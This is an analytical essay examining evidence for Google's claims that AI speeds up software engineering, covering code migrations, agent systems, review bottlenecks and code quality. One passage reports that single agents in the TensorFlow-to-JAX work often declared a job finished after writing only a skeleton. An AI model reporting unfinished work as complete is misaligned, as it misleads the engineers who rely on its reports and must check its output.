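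Such studies can also underestimate a tool's benefit if engineers often adopt it after an unusually productive month, because their output then tends to fall back to its usual level. Here, the unchanged coding time per changelist and the early peak make an overestimate more likely.

Random assignment removes this problem but usually produces a wider interval. The interval from Cui and colleagues' trials of GitHub Copilot spans about 40 percentage points, compared with three for Google's adoption study. The wider interval covers most of the important uncertainty, while Google's leaves out what may be the largest part.

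### A better test with the floating button

Google could have estimated the effect of Transform Code without keeping it from anyone. The floating button led many more people to use the feature, and Google chose at random who saw the button. Any difference in changelists between those who saw it and those who didn't would therefore have come from the button, almost certainly through the extra use of Transform Code.

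If 20% of engineers without the button used the feature during the test, 64% more users would bring the share to about 33% in the group with the button. If using Transform Code really raises output by 17.5%, the additional 13% of engineers would raise their group's output by about 2.2%. If the gain came only from the timing of adoption, the two groups would submit the same number of changelists.

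One month might be too short to detect a difference of 2.2%, but a longer and larger test probably could have, since the build-repair test detected a difference of about 2%. A test of the button would have measured the effect on people who needed a nudge to try the feature, which may be smaller than the effect on enthusiasts.

The same approach would work for newer tools. TechSpot reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google is moving towards agents. The company could give randomly chosen engineers extra training or more prominent buttons for these agents and then count everyone's changelists. Nobody would have to work without AI.

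## How does AI-driven code migration work, and how much effort did it save?

Transform Code makes one small edit at an engineer's request, whereas a code migration needs thousands of related edits to many teams' code and can take years by hand. Google has described in particular detail how Google Ads, its advertising business, changed its identifiers from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. The engineers estimate that AI halved the time this migration took, but nobody recorded the hours.

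### Running out of numbers

Google Ads gives every user, merchant and campaign a numeric ID. Programmers originally stored these IDs as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. Nikolov and Taneja (2024) explain in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* that Google Ads has dozens of kinds of ID and expected them to outgrow this limit much sooner than planned. A 64-bit integer can reach about 9.2 quintillion, which should be enough.

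*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the work with an imaginary toy shop. The shop's code describes each toy in a protocol buffer, Google's usual format for structured data, with a field named `toy_id` of type `int32`. Changing the type to `int64` means replacing only two characters, but the difficulty is in all the other code that uses the ID.

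One line in the shop's code copies the ID into a 32-bit variable. That line stops compiling once the ID's type changes to 64 bits, so engineers find it quickly. Another line checks the first bit of the ID to tell when the toy was made. That bit is at position 31 in a 32-bit number and position 63 in a 64-bit one, so the 31 in the code has to become 63. The old line still compiles, so an engineer who overlooks it gets no warning.

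The tests also need IDs above the old limit, because only those could reveal a mistake. A test that uses an ID of 1 passes whether or not the code can handle large IDs, since 1 fits in both the old and new types.

Nikolov and Taneja put the number of affected places in Google Ads at tens of thousands, spread over thousands of files.

### Why older tools fell short

Google had automated large code changes long before it had LLMs. *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter in *Software Engineering at Google*, describes tools that analyse the structure of code and apply a fixed rule wherever it matches, such as renaming a function. A system called Rosie splits the result into small changelists, tests them and sends them to reviewers. Google could submit thousands of these changes a day. As a rule of thumb, learning the tools was worthwhile for any change with more than 500 edits.

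Fixed rules work well when the edits are all similar. But an ID may pass through calculations, database queries, tests and variables with different names, and each of these patterns would need its own rule in each programming language. The IDs in Google Ads were also plain integers, so searching for their type would have turned up many unrelated numbers.

Most of the changes Wright describes barely affect what a program does. Changing an ID is riskier, because programs will start to produce and store numbers they have never handled before.

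About three years before Ziftci and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's engineers migrated one ID by hand, which took around two years. They searched the codebase with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and then edited the code themselves. In the toy shop, a search for `toy_id` would also find an unrelated field named `toy_id_processed`. A search for `getToyId` would find the line that checks the first bit, but the results wouldn't show that the 31 on that line mattered.

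### From references to edits

The AI system runs every night until there are no more places to change. It first uses Kythe, an index of the links between parts of Google's code, to find every direct use of `toy_id`, then everything that refers to those places, and so on for up to five links. In the toy shop's code, a line that reads the ID is one link away, the function containing that line is two, and code that calls the function is three.

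This produces a list that includes many places that need no change and can miss places more than five links away. Ziftci and colleagues considered tracing more exactly how data moves through the code, but judged that it would need too much computing and too many rules. They accepted a rough list and relied on the model to make up for it.

Simple automatic rules then sort the list:

| Category | Example from the toy shop | What happens next |
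|---|---|---|
| Not migrated: certainly needs a change | A test with the ID −5, which fits in 32 bits | The model edits it |
| Irrelevant: certainly needs no change | A line that only names a function | The system drops it |
| Relevant: uses the ID and may need a change | The line that checks the ID's first bit | The model looks at it |
| Left over: fits none of the other categories | No example given | A developer decides, and the next run follows the decision |

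For each file, the model receives the full text, comments marking the lines that probably need changing, and an instruction in English. For Java, the instruction is to change `toy_id` to a `long` (a 64-bit integer), update the code that refers to it, and use IDs above ten billion in the tests. For example, a test ID of 1 becomes 10000000001.

The marked lines are suggestions, and the model can change other lines too. One of the shop's tests picks a random number, multiplies it by ten and uses the result as an ID a few lines later. Kythe marks the line that uses the ID, but the numbers that need to be larger are further up. The model can change them because it is given the whole file. In another example, it updated an ID in a test and the matching number in a database query that the code stored as ordinary text.

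Google used a version of Gemini that it had trained on its own code, with no extra training for this migration. The model's answers varied even at the setting that should make them most predictable, so the system tried each file three times and picked at random among the successful attempts.

### Six checks, then people

The system checks each edited file in six steps:

1. Did the model return a complete answer?
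2. Did it change anything besides spaces and line breaks?
3. Is the file still valid code, with a different structure from the original?
4. Does the model, shown the file before and after, agree that the change was necessary?
5. Does the code compile?
6. Do the tests pass?

The system runs the checks that need the least computation first, so it doesn't compile and test an edit that only added a blank line. The fourth check is probably the weakest, because a model that misinterpreted the code while editing it may do so again. Tests are better evidence, but in this migration the model also rewrites some of them.

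If a file fails any check, the system discards the edit and leaves the file to a developer. The toolkit that Nikolov and Taneja describe could also give the model the error message from a failed build or test and ask it to fix the problem. They report that the model was 91% accurate in Java at predicting whether a file needed an edit. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of files needed one, because if nine out of ten did, a model that always predicted an edit would have been about as accurate.

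Developers then review every changed file, correct mistakes, and send the changelists to the code's owners. Wright reports that owners often gave the older automatic changes only a quick look, because they trusted the engineers behind them. That trust was reasonable when one rule produced every edit, since a rule that worked in a hundred places would probably work in the next. But an LLM can make a different mistake in each file, so if owners review its edits just as quickly, catching those mistakes depends mostly on the developers' own review.

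Teams also need to update every program that reads an ID before any program writes a large one. Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (editions)* warns that a program that still uses 32-bit numbers will cut off the extra bits of a larger one, so it would read toy 4,294,967,301 as toy 5. Two of the 39 migrations in Google's case study were so widespread that the code's owners had to release them slowly and watch for problems, and the AI system did not help with that step.

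### Who made the edits?

In the case study, three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs over twelve months. They submitted 595 changelists, and two of the developers accounted for 91% of them. The changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams.

| Who edited the code | Changelists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model first, then a developer | 229 | 38% |
| Developers alone | 152 | 26% |

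The model started about three quarters of the changelists, and developers edited just over half of those before submitting them. Even when the model made all the edits, a developer checked them and an owner approved them.

Ziftci and colleagues counted characters as well as changelists, because a changelist count gives a one-line fix the same weight as a change to fifty files. They used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, the edit distance between 31 and 63 is two.

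When the model started a changelist, Google credited it with the character edits needed to turn the original code into the model's version, and credited the developer with the edits needed to turn that version into the submitted one. When a developer worked alone, all the edits counted as human. The 39 migrations took 93,574 character edits, of which the model made 64,996 (69.46%) and developers made 28,578 (30.54%).

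This method leaves out some of the developers' work. If a developer tries three solutions and keeps the last, only the last counts. It can also credit the model for edits that nobody kept. If the model makes a ten-character edit and a developer reverses it, each is credited with ten characters, even though the file ends up unchanged. The 69% is therefore the model's share of the editing, which may differ from its share of the code Google kept.

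Edit distance is also a poor guide to difficulty. Changing 31 to 63 counts as only two characters, even though an engineer has to understand what the line does. A routine change to a test ID, from `1` to `10000000001L` (the L marks a 64-bit number in Java), counts as eleven. Ziftci and colleagues concede that their measure may not fully capture mental effort.

At five characters a second, someone could type 93,574 characters in a little over five hours. That was a year's output from three developers, who may also have had other work, so typing was a tiny part of the job. If AI saved a lot of time, the savings came from working out what to change, or from the rest of the system making it faster to find the code to change and test the edits.

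### What went wrong

The model sometimes made needless edits, such as spreading one line over three or adding a comment that repeated a variable's name. The automatic checks rejected many of these, but a developer then had to make the required change by hand. In total, developers wrote 26% of changelists by hand and made 31% of edits. Ziftci and colleagues attribute all of this manual work to such "hallucinations", but their paper also describes several other reasons why developers had to step in.

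Some files were too long for the model to process in full. The model also did badly in Dart, a programming language that made up little of its training data, and its share of the edits was lower for IDs that appeared in a lot of Dart code. Trying again sometimes helped, but developers couldn't tell how many attempts a file would need and disliked having to give up and edit the file themselves.

Other problems had little to do with the model. If a team's tests were already failing, even a correct edit failed the sixth check, and the developers had to ask the team to fix its tests first. The older system for large changes ignored existing failures. Some tests also compared a program's output with a stored copy, and updating the copy required special tools that the AI system couldn't run.

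Developers also needed practice. They began with small IDs and made more of the edits by hand while they learned to use the system. Later they took on larger IDs, including one that affected 418 files, where the model made 72% of the edits.

A better model would make fewer needless edits and handle long files and Dart better. Newer versions of Gemini can already read much longer inputs. A better model would help less with broken tests or slow releases, which may take up a growing share of the time as editing gets faster.

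### Is the AI share 69% or 80%?

Google more often quotes a higher figure for this work than the 69% that Ziftci and colleagues report. Nikolov and Taneja wrote in July 2024 that AI had authored 80% of the code modifications in the submitted changelists, and the January 2025 report by Nikolov and colleagues gives the same figure. Ziftci and colleagues describe both publications as earlier accounts of the same work, but they don't explain why their figure is lower.

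The two figures may cover different periods, or Google may have counted the edits differently. For example, the 80% may exclude changelists that developers wrote alone. The model's 64,996 characters would be 80% of the rest if developers had edited about 16,200 characters in changelists that the model started and 12,300 in their own. That would be about 81 characters per changelist written by hand, which is believable, but this explanation is only a guess that fits the numbers.

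*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* repeats the 80% figure in 2026 and describes it as the share of code changes that AI "fully" authored. In the case study, the model worked alone on only 36% of changelists, but readers could easily take the description to mean that four out of five needed no human edits.

The 69% is the better figure because Ziftci and colleagues explain how they calculated it and count the changelists written by hand. Nikolov and Taneja also report that over 75% of the characters AI changed in this and other migrations reached the monorepo. That figure measures how much of the AI's work developers kept, but not how much they had to add.

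All these percentages describe migrations, where one instruction applies to thousands of similar places. They are separate from the AI share of everyday code.

### Did AI halve the time?

Nikolov and colleagues chose to judge migrations by total time from start to finish. This is a sensible measure because it includes the time people spend checking the AI's code. A tool that writes a lot of code but leaves people to spend weeks checking it would still score well on the share of code written by AI.

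Google measured total time least well. Ziftci and colleagues interviewed the three developers after the migrations, and the developers estimated that the system had cut total time by 50% compared with their earlier attempts. The researchers had no record of the hours spent, and no comparison group did similar migrations without AI.

The two-year manual migration isn't a usable baseline either, because it may have involved a much more widely used ID, or people who worked on it only occasionally. Comparing its one ID in two years with the new system's 39 in one year would imply a 78-fold speedup, which nobody at Google suggests.

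An estimate like this is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If developers spend six months on a migration with AI and guess that it would have taken twelve without, they estimate that AI saved half the time. The true saving is a third if the work would have taken nine months without AI, and 60% if it would have taken fifteen.

The developers had done such work before, so their guess is better informed than most. But they had also helped shape the system through their feedback, which Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Those tasks took only a few hours, though, and a difference may be easier to notice in a project that lasts months.

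Ziftci and colleagues trust the estimate's direction, that the model saved time, because it started 74% of the changelists and made 69% of the edits. These figures only weakly support the claim that it halved the total time. If the model did 70% of the editing and nothing else got faster, the total time would halve only if editing had taken up about 71% of it. Editing probably took up less than that, given the time needed to find references, run tests, review and release.

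The system did speed up some of those other steps, which makes a large saving more plausible but harder to credit to AI. The developers praised the list of references, which was much more accurate than their old text searches. They also liked that the system tested each change overnight, whereas before they had to start the tests and wait. Neither improvement needs an LLM, and Ziftci and colleagues accept that they can't separate the contributions of the different parts without a controlled experiment.

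It is also unclear whose time the estimate includes. If reviewers spent an average of 15 minutes on each of the 595 changelists, review would have taken about 150 hours. They would have had much the same changes to review if people had written them, so counting those hours would bring the saving below 50%. Nikolov and Taneja do mention that other teams benefited, because one engineer could prepare all the changes and much less coordination was needed.

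A substantial saving still seems likely, because developers made no edits to more than a third of the changelists and the system spared them much of the searching and waiting that had made the manual migration slow. But a true saving of 30% or 60% would fit the evidence about as well as 50%.

Google could have measured the LLM's contribution more directly. Of the 39 IDs, 23 needed fewer than 1,000 character edits each. The developers could have chosen half of those at random, migrated them without the LLM but with the same reference list and automatic tests, and logged their hours for both halves. The result would have been rough, and some of the work tedious, but it would have separated the LLM's effect from that of the list and tests.

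Google was still using AI to migrate IDs in May 2026, according to *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026). *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, published the same month, repeats the 50% saving without a new measurement. At least four Google publications have given this figure since 2024, and all appear to rely on the judgement of the same small group of engineers.

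## Do the savings hold for other migrations and for AI agents?

For some migrations outside Google Ads, Google claims savings much larger than 50%. Engineers estimated that AI saved 89% of the time on parts of a switch from one Java library to another, and the company reports that AI agents made rewriting machine-learning models six times faster. Both figures come from small selections of the work. For most of its other migrations, Google has published how much code changed but not how many hours the work took.

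### Three more migrations from the 2025 report

Nikolov and colleagues describe three other migrations that used much the same toolkit as the Google Ads migration. They counted a migration as a success if AI saved at least half of the total time, but they report the time saved for only one.

Many of Google's Java tests still used JUnit3, an outdated version of a testing library. A person can convert a test to JUnit4 fairly easily by removing some old code and marking each test with `@Test`, but there were too many odd cases for a fixed rule to handle. Google already had a list of the files, so it didn't need the difficult search that the ID migration required. Its instructions to the model were the steps a person would follow.

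In three months, Google changed 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines, or about 28 lines per file. About 87% of the AI's code entered the repository unchanged. Engineers evidently had little to correct, but they still had to read all of the code. Nikolov and colleagues don't estimate the hours saved.

Migrating tests carries a particular risk, because a converted test can pass without checking anything. The system ran each converted file to check that its tests passed, but JUnit4 skips any test without the `@Test` annotation. If the model left one out, the rest of the file would still pass and only a careful reviewer would notice.

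The 89% figure comes from replacing Joda time, a Java library for dates and times, with the standard `java.time`. Many of these edits are direct swaps, such as `Duration.ofMillis()` for `Duration.millis()`. Others are harder, such as replacing Joda's type for an interval between two moments, which has no equivalent in `java.time`. If a widely used function returns an interval, switching it to a different type may require changes to hundreds of files.

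Google used its code index, Kythe, to group files that had to change together, so the model could edit a small group all at once. Very large groups needed careful ordering. When only half of a connected system could change, engineers had to add code to convert between the old and new types.

Technical leads estimated that the AI tool saved about 89% of the time on the small groups, based on comparing their experience of it with the earlier manual work. The migration was still under way, and the large groups could lower the average a lot. If small groups made up half of the manual work and AI saved only 30% on the rest, the overall saving would be about 60%.

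Google also used AI to remove old experiment flags, which switch trial features on or off. Suppose a flag determines whether users see a new button or an old one, and Google decides to keep the new one. Someone should then delete the flag, the code for the old button, and any tests of it. Google's experiment system can list flags whose values haven't changed for a long time. The model handled the main code well.

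The tests were the hard part. Developers often gave the flag a slightly different name in tests, so a text search missed it. Google therefore had the model first mark the matching name with a comment. Some tests also covered several flags at once, which makes it difficult even for a person to decide what to delete. Nikolov and colleagues don't report how much time was saved or how many flags were removed.

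### Reviewers set the pace

Google limited how many JUnit changes it generated each week because engineers couldn't review them any faster. Engineers reviewed about 82 files a day on average over the three months, or about 65 working days. A model that could convert 1,000 files a day would not have finished the migration any sooner.

Google can't easily add reviewers, because a code owner has to approve each change and owners have other work. In the Joda migration, it started with directories whose owners had time for reviews. It slowed some migrations both to fit reviewers' time and to release the changes to users gradually.

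Review also limits the total effort that AI can save. If editing a file by hand takes w minutes and reviewing it takes r, a perfect model that edits instantly saves a share of

w / (w + r).

If a change takes 20 minutes to edit and five to review, automating the editing can save at most 80% of the time. If reviewers need ten minutes because they trust the model less than they would a colleague, the total falls from 25 minutes to ten, a saving of 60%.

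### Moving Google's services to Arm

One way to avoid the review limit is to make changes without asking each team to review them. Google did this for some changes when it prepared its services to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it had long used. The two kinds of processor use different instructions, so a program built for one won't run on the other.

*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, by Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), covers the first 30,000 or so of more than 100,000 software packages. Google began with a few very large services, using dedicated engineers and weekly meetings. The engineers expected deep incompatibilities but mostly found small ones. For example, some tests required a decimal number to match exactly, although the two processors can produce slightly different results. One engineer quoted in *At Google, the future is multiarch*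 (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025) recalled that "the majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff".

Christopher and colleagues gathered 38,156 changelists from the migration and had a Gemini model sort them into 16 categories of work. They don't report how often the model miscategorized a changelist. About 84% of the changelists dealt with building, testing and release settings, and only 1% adapted the programs' own code to the new processor.

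Most of this work didn't need an LLM. Rosie, Google's older system for large-scale changes, generated 84% of the changelists, many of which added a single line that made the release system build for Arm too. Another automatic system then gradually moved each program onto Arm machines and moved it back if it crashed or slowed down.

Early on, owners refused the change for about 5% of packages. The rate fell to 0.6% over the next 600 packages as teams came to trust the process, and in the final phase Google approved the changes centrally. Central approval is reasonable for a predictable one-line change with automatic rollback, but it would be much riskier for an LLM's less predictable edits.

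### An agent for what was left

Rosie can't respond to an unexpected error, so Google built an AI agent called CogniPort for programs that failed to build or failed their tests on Arm. One part of the agent edits code until the program builds, another edits it until a test passes, and a third decides which of them to run next. Each can search the code, change files and read the error messages from its last attempt.

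Going by the percentages Christopher and colleagues give for each category, Rosie left about 2,800 changelists of the kinds CogniPort could attempt, or 7% of the total. These were probably harder than average, but even an agent that fixed them all would have made only a small share of the migration's changes.

To test CogniPort, the researchers undid past changes and checked whether the agent could repair the resulting failures. They used only changes they could undo cleanly and that had an identifiable build or test to check. Only 245 of about 34,000 changes in the suitable categories qualified, and CogniPort succeeded on 30% of those 245.

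Christopher and colleagues call this result "directional", meaning a rough guide, for good reasons. A wrong repair counts as a success if it passes the test. Undoing one change in an otherwise finished migration also creates an easier problem than the original engineer faced, because everything around it already works on Arm. The model's training data may also have included some of the original fixes, although the researchers found no sign of copying in a sample of its answers.

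In December 2026, Ranganathan and Dobson updated their post to report that newer Gemini models had raised the success rate to 73.5%. The rise is too large to be due to chance. Better models are probably the main reason, though some of the rise could come from a year of tuning the agent on the same problems, or from newer training data containing more of the answers. By then, Google had moved about 60,000 packages, which account for around 75% of its servers' computing time. The update doesn't separate the agent's contribution from that of ordinary automation.

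Neither publication reports how many hours the agent saved. A success rate still translates into time saved more directly than code completion's acceptance rate does, because the tests reject most failures before anyone has to read them. If each repair takes an engineer an hour by hand and checking a successful one takes 15 minutes, the agent saves about 23% of the time at a 30% success rate and about 55% at 73.5%.

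### What was six times faster?

Pichai announced in April 2026 that agents and engineers had completed a complex migration "6x faster than we could have a year ago", according to Google Cloud's keynote transcript (2026). Free Press Journal instead reports the comparison as one with engineers alone. Rogers and Ranganathan confirmed in May that Pichai meant moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks for building such models. Google now prefers JAX because it works better with the company's own AI chips.

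TensorFlow and JAX differ in ways that are easy to miss. One common component adds 0.001 to a calculation by default in TensorFlow but 0.00001 in the JAX version, so a line-by-line translation runs without errors but gives slightly different numbers. A production model may also depend on thousands of lines of code in other files.

In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe how Google divided the work among agents. A planner uses Kythe to find everything that a model depends on, then writes a plan that starts with the parts that depend on nothing else. An orchestrator passes the plan, a few steps at a time, to a coder, which writes the new code, builds it and tests it. Single agents often declared a job finished after writing only a skeleton, so when the coder stops, the system prompts it to check its work against the task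 once more.

The agents also receive written guidance on Google's style and the differences between the frameworks. Google generated part of this guidance from two YouTube models that engineers had migrated by hand.

The evidence for the speedup consists of two timed models and an estimate for some small ones:

| Models | Work by hand | Reviewing and fixing the agents' code | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
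| Smaller production model | About 16 hours | About 2 hours | 8 times |
| Larger production model | About 32 hours | About 5 hours | 6.4 times |
| Small open-source models | Not given | Not given | 1.7 times, estimated by experts |

These figures count only human work, not the time the agents spent running. They somewhat understate the savings, because the agents also wrote tests that the engineers had not written. But two models is a very small sample, and these two may have been unusually favourable to the agents. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues describe only two production models as migrated by hand, and the written guidance was based on those migrations. Google probably timed the same two models. If so, the agents had instructions based on correct migrations of the very models they were migrating.

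Results on six other YouTube models were weaker. For each one, people wrote a checklist of what the new version should contain, and an AI judge checked the agents' code against it. The full system satisfied 78% of the items on average, compared with 40% for a single agent without the special guidance. On the two largest models, it satisfied only 65% and 59%, so engineers would have had a lot to add. The paper gives no times for these six.

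Pichai's word "completed" is also hard to match with the technical account. In March, Google still had thousands of models to migrate, and many of the models the agents had rewritten were not yet in use. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues expected to have a more precise measure of the time saved only after many more models were in use. Pichai may have meant a particular batch of models, but he didn't specify one.

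Rogers and Ranganathan describe a much longer job than the paper does. They write that work that once took "several SWE-months" (months of a software engineer's time) now takes a few weeks, whereas the larger model in the paper took 32 hours to migrate by hand. They may be counting work outside the paper's timings, such as diagnosing why a new version trains badly. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues say this kind of debugging still takes work, and they hope to build agents for it.

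If so, the whole job could speed up by far less than a factor of six. Suppose rewriting the code takes 32 hours of a 160-hour migration. Cutting those 32 hours to five shortens the total to 133 hours, a saving of 17%. A sixfold speedup of the whole job would require agents to speed up everything else almost as much, and Google has published no measurement of that.

### Two years in three months

Even less is known about the eightfold speedup that Pichai forecast for a Chrome team in July 2026. He didn't name the project, give the team's size, or say who made the original two-year estimate or when.

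The number of people matters because Pichai compared calendar time. Two engineers working for 24 months and 16 engineers working for three months both put in 48 months of work. Adding people rarely shortens a project in proportion, but a project that gets more staff along with new AI tools will finish sooner for both reasons.

The original schedule may also have allowed for interruptions, or for engineers who worked on the project only part of the time. Google doesn't appear to have published a technical account of the project or its outcome, so the figure is best read as a hope one team expressed in July.

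Also in July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Google Cloud unveils agent tool for faster AI upgrades* that an agent system could upgrade products to newer AI models in hours instead of months. These upgrades involve little code migration. In one example from Google Cloud, a team that dubs videos wanted to replace its specially trained model with a standard one. The translated speech had to match the length of the original without changing its meaning. The team supplied examples of correct answers, and the agents repeatedly rewrote the standard model's instructions and tested the results.

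### Why migrations suit AI

Migrations suit AI partly because the edits repeat. An engineer can spend a week writing and testing instructions and then apply them to thousands of files, but that week would be wasted on a one-time change.

The existing program also shows what the new one should do. When a team builds a new feature, someone has to decide how it should behave, and a model can misunderstand that decision. In most migrations the behaviour should stay the same, so a system can run the old tests after each edit and try again if one fails. For the move to JAX, Rogers and Ranganathan describe a search for the input that produces the largest difference between the outputs of the old and new versions of a component. If that difference is tiny, the translation is probably right.

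People have to do more where these conditions are weaker. The YouTube models came without tests the agents could simply reuse, so Google needed checklists and expert review. The flags were hardest to remove from the tests, because the expected behaviour was changing there.

Some of these migrations would not have happened without AI. Nikolov and colleagues report that it completed complex migrations that had stalled for years. In those cases, the benefit is a tidier codebase, which may speed up later work. Engineers gain no hours for other work, because nobody was going to spend time on the migration.

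### Why the best projects don't give an average

Google chose these migrations because they suited AI. Nikolov and colleagues looked for work that was hard to do with older tools and large enough to justify the effort. That was a sensible way to save time, but it means the results can't represent migrations in general, let alone the rest of an engineer's work.

Teams also choose which files to migrate first within a project. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Asana, a maker of work-management software, first used LLMs on more than 4,000 old test files. It finished about a quarter of them, starting with those that offered the most benefit for the effort. Multiplying the time saved on that quarter by four would overestimate the saving on the whole project. Extrapolating from Google's 89% figure for small groups of Joda files has the same problem.

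Executives then choose again when they decide which project to mention in a speech. Suppose ten projects would each take a year without AI, and AI makes nine of them 1.5 times as fast and one six times as fast. The ten years of work shrink to just over six, a speedup of about 1.6, but the executive mentions the project that became six times as fast.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. A project can look exceptionally fast because AI helped a great deal or because someone overestimated how long it would take by hand. If Google picks the most impressive figure from dozens of projects, it will tend to pick a project whose manual estimate was too high. In a fairer test, Google would choose the projects and record the manual estimates before the work starts, then publish every result, including those for projects the agents failed to finish.

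## What do engineers say about checking AI code, and what is known of its quality?

Google slowed some migrations because reviewers couldn't keep up, and checking AI code also takes time in everyday work. In a 2025 survey, Google's engineers reported that AI speeds up writing code but that checking it uses up some of the time saved. The best evidence on quality comes from a year of C++ code at Google. Engineers undid AI-generated changes slightly less often than human-written ones, but AI-generated changes failed to build more often, and functions written mostly by AI used more computing power.

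### The 2025 survey of Google's engineers

In the third quarter of 2025, Google asked its software engineers how AI tools had affected their development workflows over the previous three months. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes what researchers found in 1,110 written answers.

The researchers sorted the comments by what engineers used AI for and by the benefits and problems they mentioned. More than 600 comments were about generating code. Finding information, reviewing code and testing each drew over 150, and six other uses, such as debugging and writing documentation, drew over 50 each. Earlier questions in the survey may have prompted people to write about code generation, so these counts are only a rough guide to how engineers use AI.

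For all ten uses, engineers mentioned greater speed but also two problems: the time it takes to verify AI output, and "hallucinations", which are false statements or faulty code that a model presents as correct. Baolin and Harvey don't report how many people raised each point, or whether more than one researcher sorted the answers. The survey therefore can't show whether the time saved exceeded the time spent checking. Engineers may also misjudge both, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

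One of three tensions Baolin and Harvey identify in the answers is between writing and checking code. One engineer reported spending less time writing code but more time "babysitting the AI". Reviewers may also have more work, because an author can quickly generate a huge changelist and the reviewer still has to read every line.

Another tension is that AI lets engineers work in areas they don't know, where they are least able to spot its mistakes. One engineer compared this to "the blind leading the blind". The last tension is that AI can produce a prototype almost instantly, but turning it into a finished product by handling unusual cases and connecting the code to internal systems can take more effort than building everything by hand.

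The article also quotes figures from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people at many companies. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world. Over 80% believed AI had made them more productive, and 30% had little or no trust in AI-generated code. Google Cloud reported that 39% had little or no trust in it in the 2024 survey. These figures describe the industry, and Google's own engineers may differ.

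DORA also found that organizations with higher AI adoption delivered more software but had less stable releases. That is a correlation across companies with very different testing and review, so it is weak evidence about Google.

### From writing to checking

Chandra and Tabachnyk noted in 2024 that the author of code increasingly becomes a reviewer. Engineers who write a function by hand usually have to decide what it should do with, for example, an empty list. If they accept the function from AI instead, they can easily overlook that it doesn't handle that case.

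Brown and colleagues interviewed 12 Google developers about trust in AI tools. Developers were wary of long suggestions because they take longer to review. One developer, who didn't know C++ well enough to judge suggestions in it, had very little trust in them. Developers also said they trusted AI less with complex or sensitive work.

The researchers' logs of a million suggestions only partly match these accounts. Developers had about 21% lower odds of accepting the longest third of suggestions than the middle third, but the odds were just as low for the shortest third. They were no less likely to accept suggestions when working on high-priority issues, although urgent issues aren't necessarily risky. New employees had 7% higher odds of accepting a suggestion than people who had been at Google for one to three years, even though they presumably knew less about the company's code. These differences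 are mostly small, but they are a reason to doubt that engineers always check most carefully where mistakes are most likely or would do the most harm.

With agents, there is much more to check at once, and the author and reviewer can divide the work in different ways. Suppose a change takes an author 60 minutes to write and a colleague 15 minutes to review. With an agent, the author might spend 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the code, and the reviewer 25 minutes. The total falls from 75 minutes to 45, a saving of 40%. If the author spends five minutes and checks almost nothing, the reviewer might need an hour to sort out the problems. The author would then seem 12 times as fast, but the total would be 65 minutes, a saving of only 13%.

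Extra reviewing could also bias Google's adoption study of Transform Code. If adopters send out more code, some of the reviewing falls on colleagues who haven't adopted the tool. Those colleagues may then write fewer changelists, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The effect was probably small for Transform Code, which makes short edits, but it could be large for agents.

*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes an AI-assisted rewrite of a dashboard by a team in Google's Office of the CTO. The resulting change was too large for any one reviewer to understand. When the team split it up, the pieces depended on one another, and one waited for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main version of the code was broken.

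The team now attaches an AI-generated risk summary to each change, and reviewers can approve a change on condition that its tests pass. Boonstra also describes "approval fatigue", in which people facing a constant stream of small requests start approving them by reflex. An employee quoted in 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* likewise named human review as a bottleneck, along with slow tests and builds. Neither account includes measurements, but both agree with the survey.

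### Which studies measured quality?

Most of Google's productivity studies did not measure code quality. Paradis and colleagues didn't assess the code in their trial, and the adoption study by Tabachnyk and colleagues has no data on defects, reverted changes or later rework. The 17.5% rise in changelists could therefore include changelists that fixed problems in earlier ones.

The test of build repair did check for harm and detected none.

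*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* reports how much of the AI code that engineers accepted was still there when they submitted their changes. In September 2025, Google randomly gave 29,000 developers either its standard Gemini model or a version trained on the company's own code, mostly for use in agents. The survival rate was 16.8% higher with the customized model. If half of the standard model's code had survived, about 58% of the customized model's would have. This is good evidence that the customized model suited Google's engineers better. But everyone in the test had AI, so the result doesn't show how AI-written code compares with code written by hand.

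### A year of AI-generated C++

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using records of whether AI or a person had produced each piece of code. The records cover 3.52 million changes submitted from April 2025 to April 2026. The quality analysis covers only C++, in which Google writes much of its performance-sensitive software.

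By one count, AI's share of submitted code whose origin Google could trace rose from 29% to 69% over the year. The figures executives announced rose by a similar amount in the same period, so that growth was probably mostly real.

| Measure | AI-generated changes compared with human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Median size | 89 lines, compared with 33 |
| Review comments | 1.39 times as many |
| Discussions that block submission until resolved | 1.92 times as many |
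| Rounds of review | 1.24 times as many |
| Time until submission | 1.19 times as long |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times the rate |
| Errors found by sanitizers, which watch for faults such as memory errors as a program runs | About 1.3 times the rate |
| Reverted changes | About 0.9 times the rate |

Tran and colleagues conclude that AI-generated changes take much more effort to review. But the review figures are unadjusted, and the typical AI-generated change was 2.7 times as large. It drew only 1.39 times as many comments, so reviewers probably made fewer comments per line. The code may have had fewer problems, or reviewers may have read large changes less closely, and the comparison doesn't show which.

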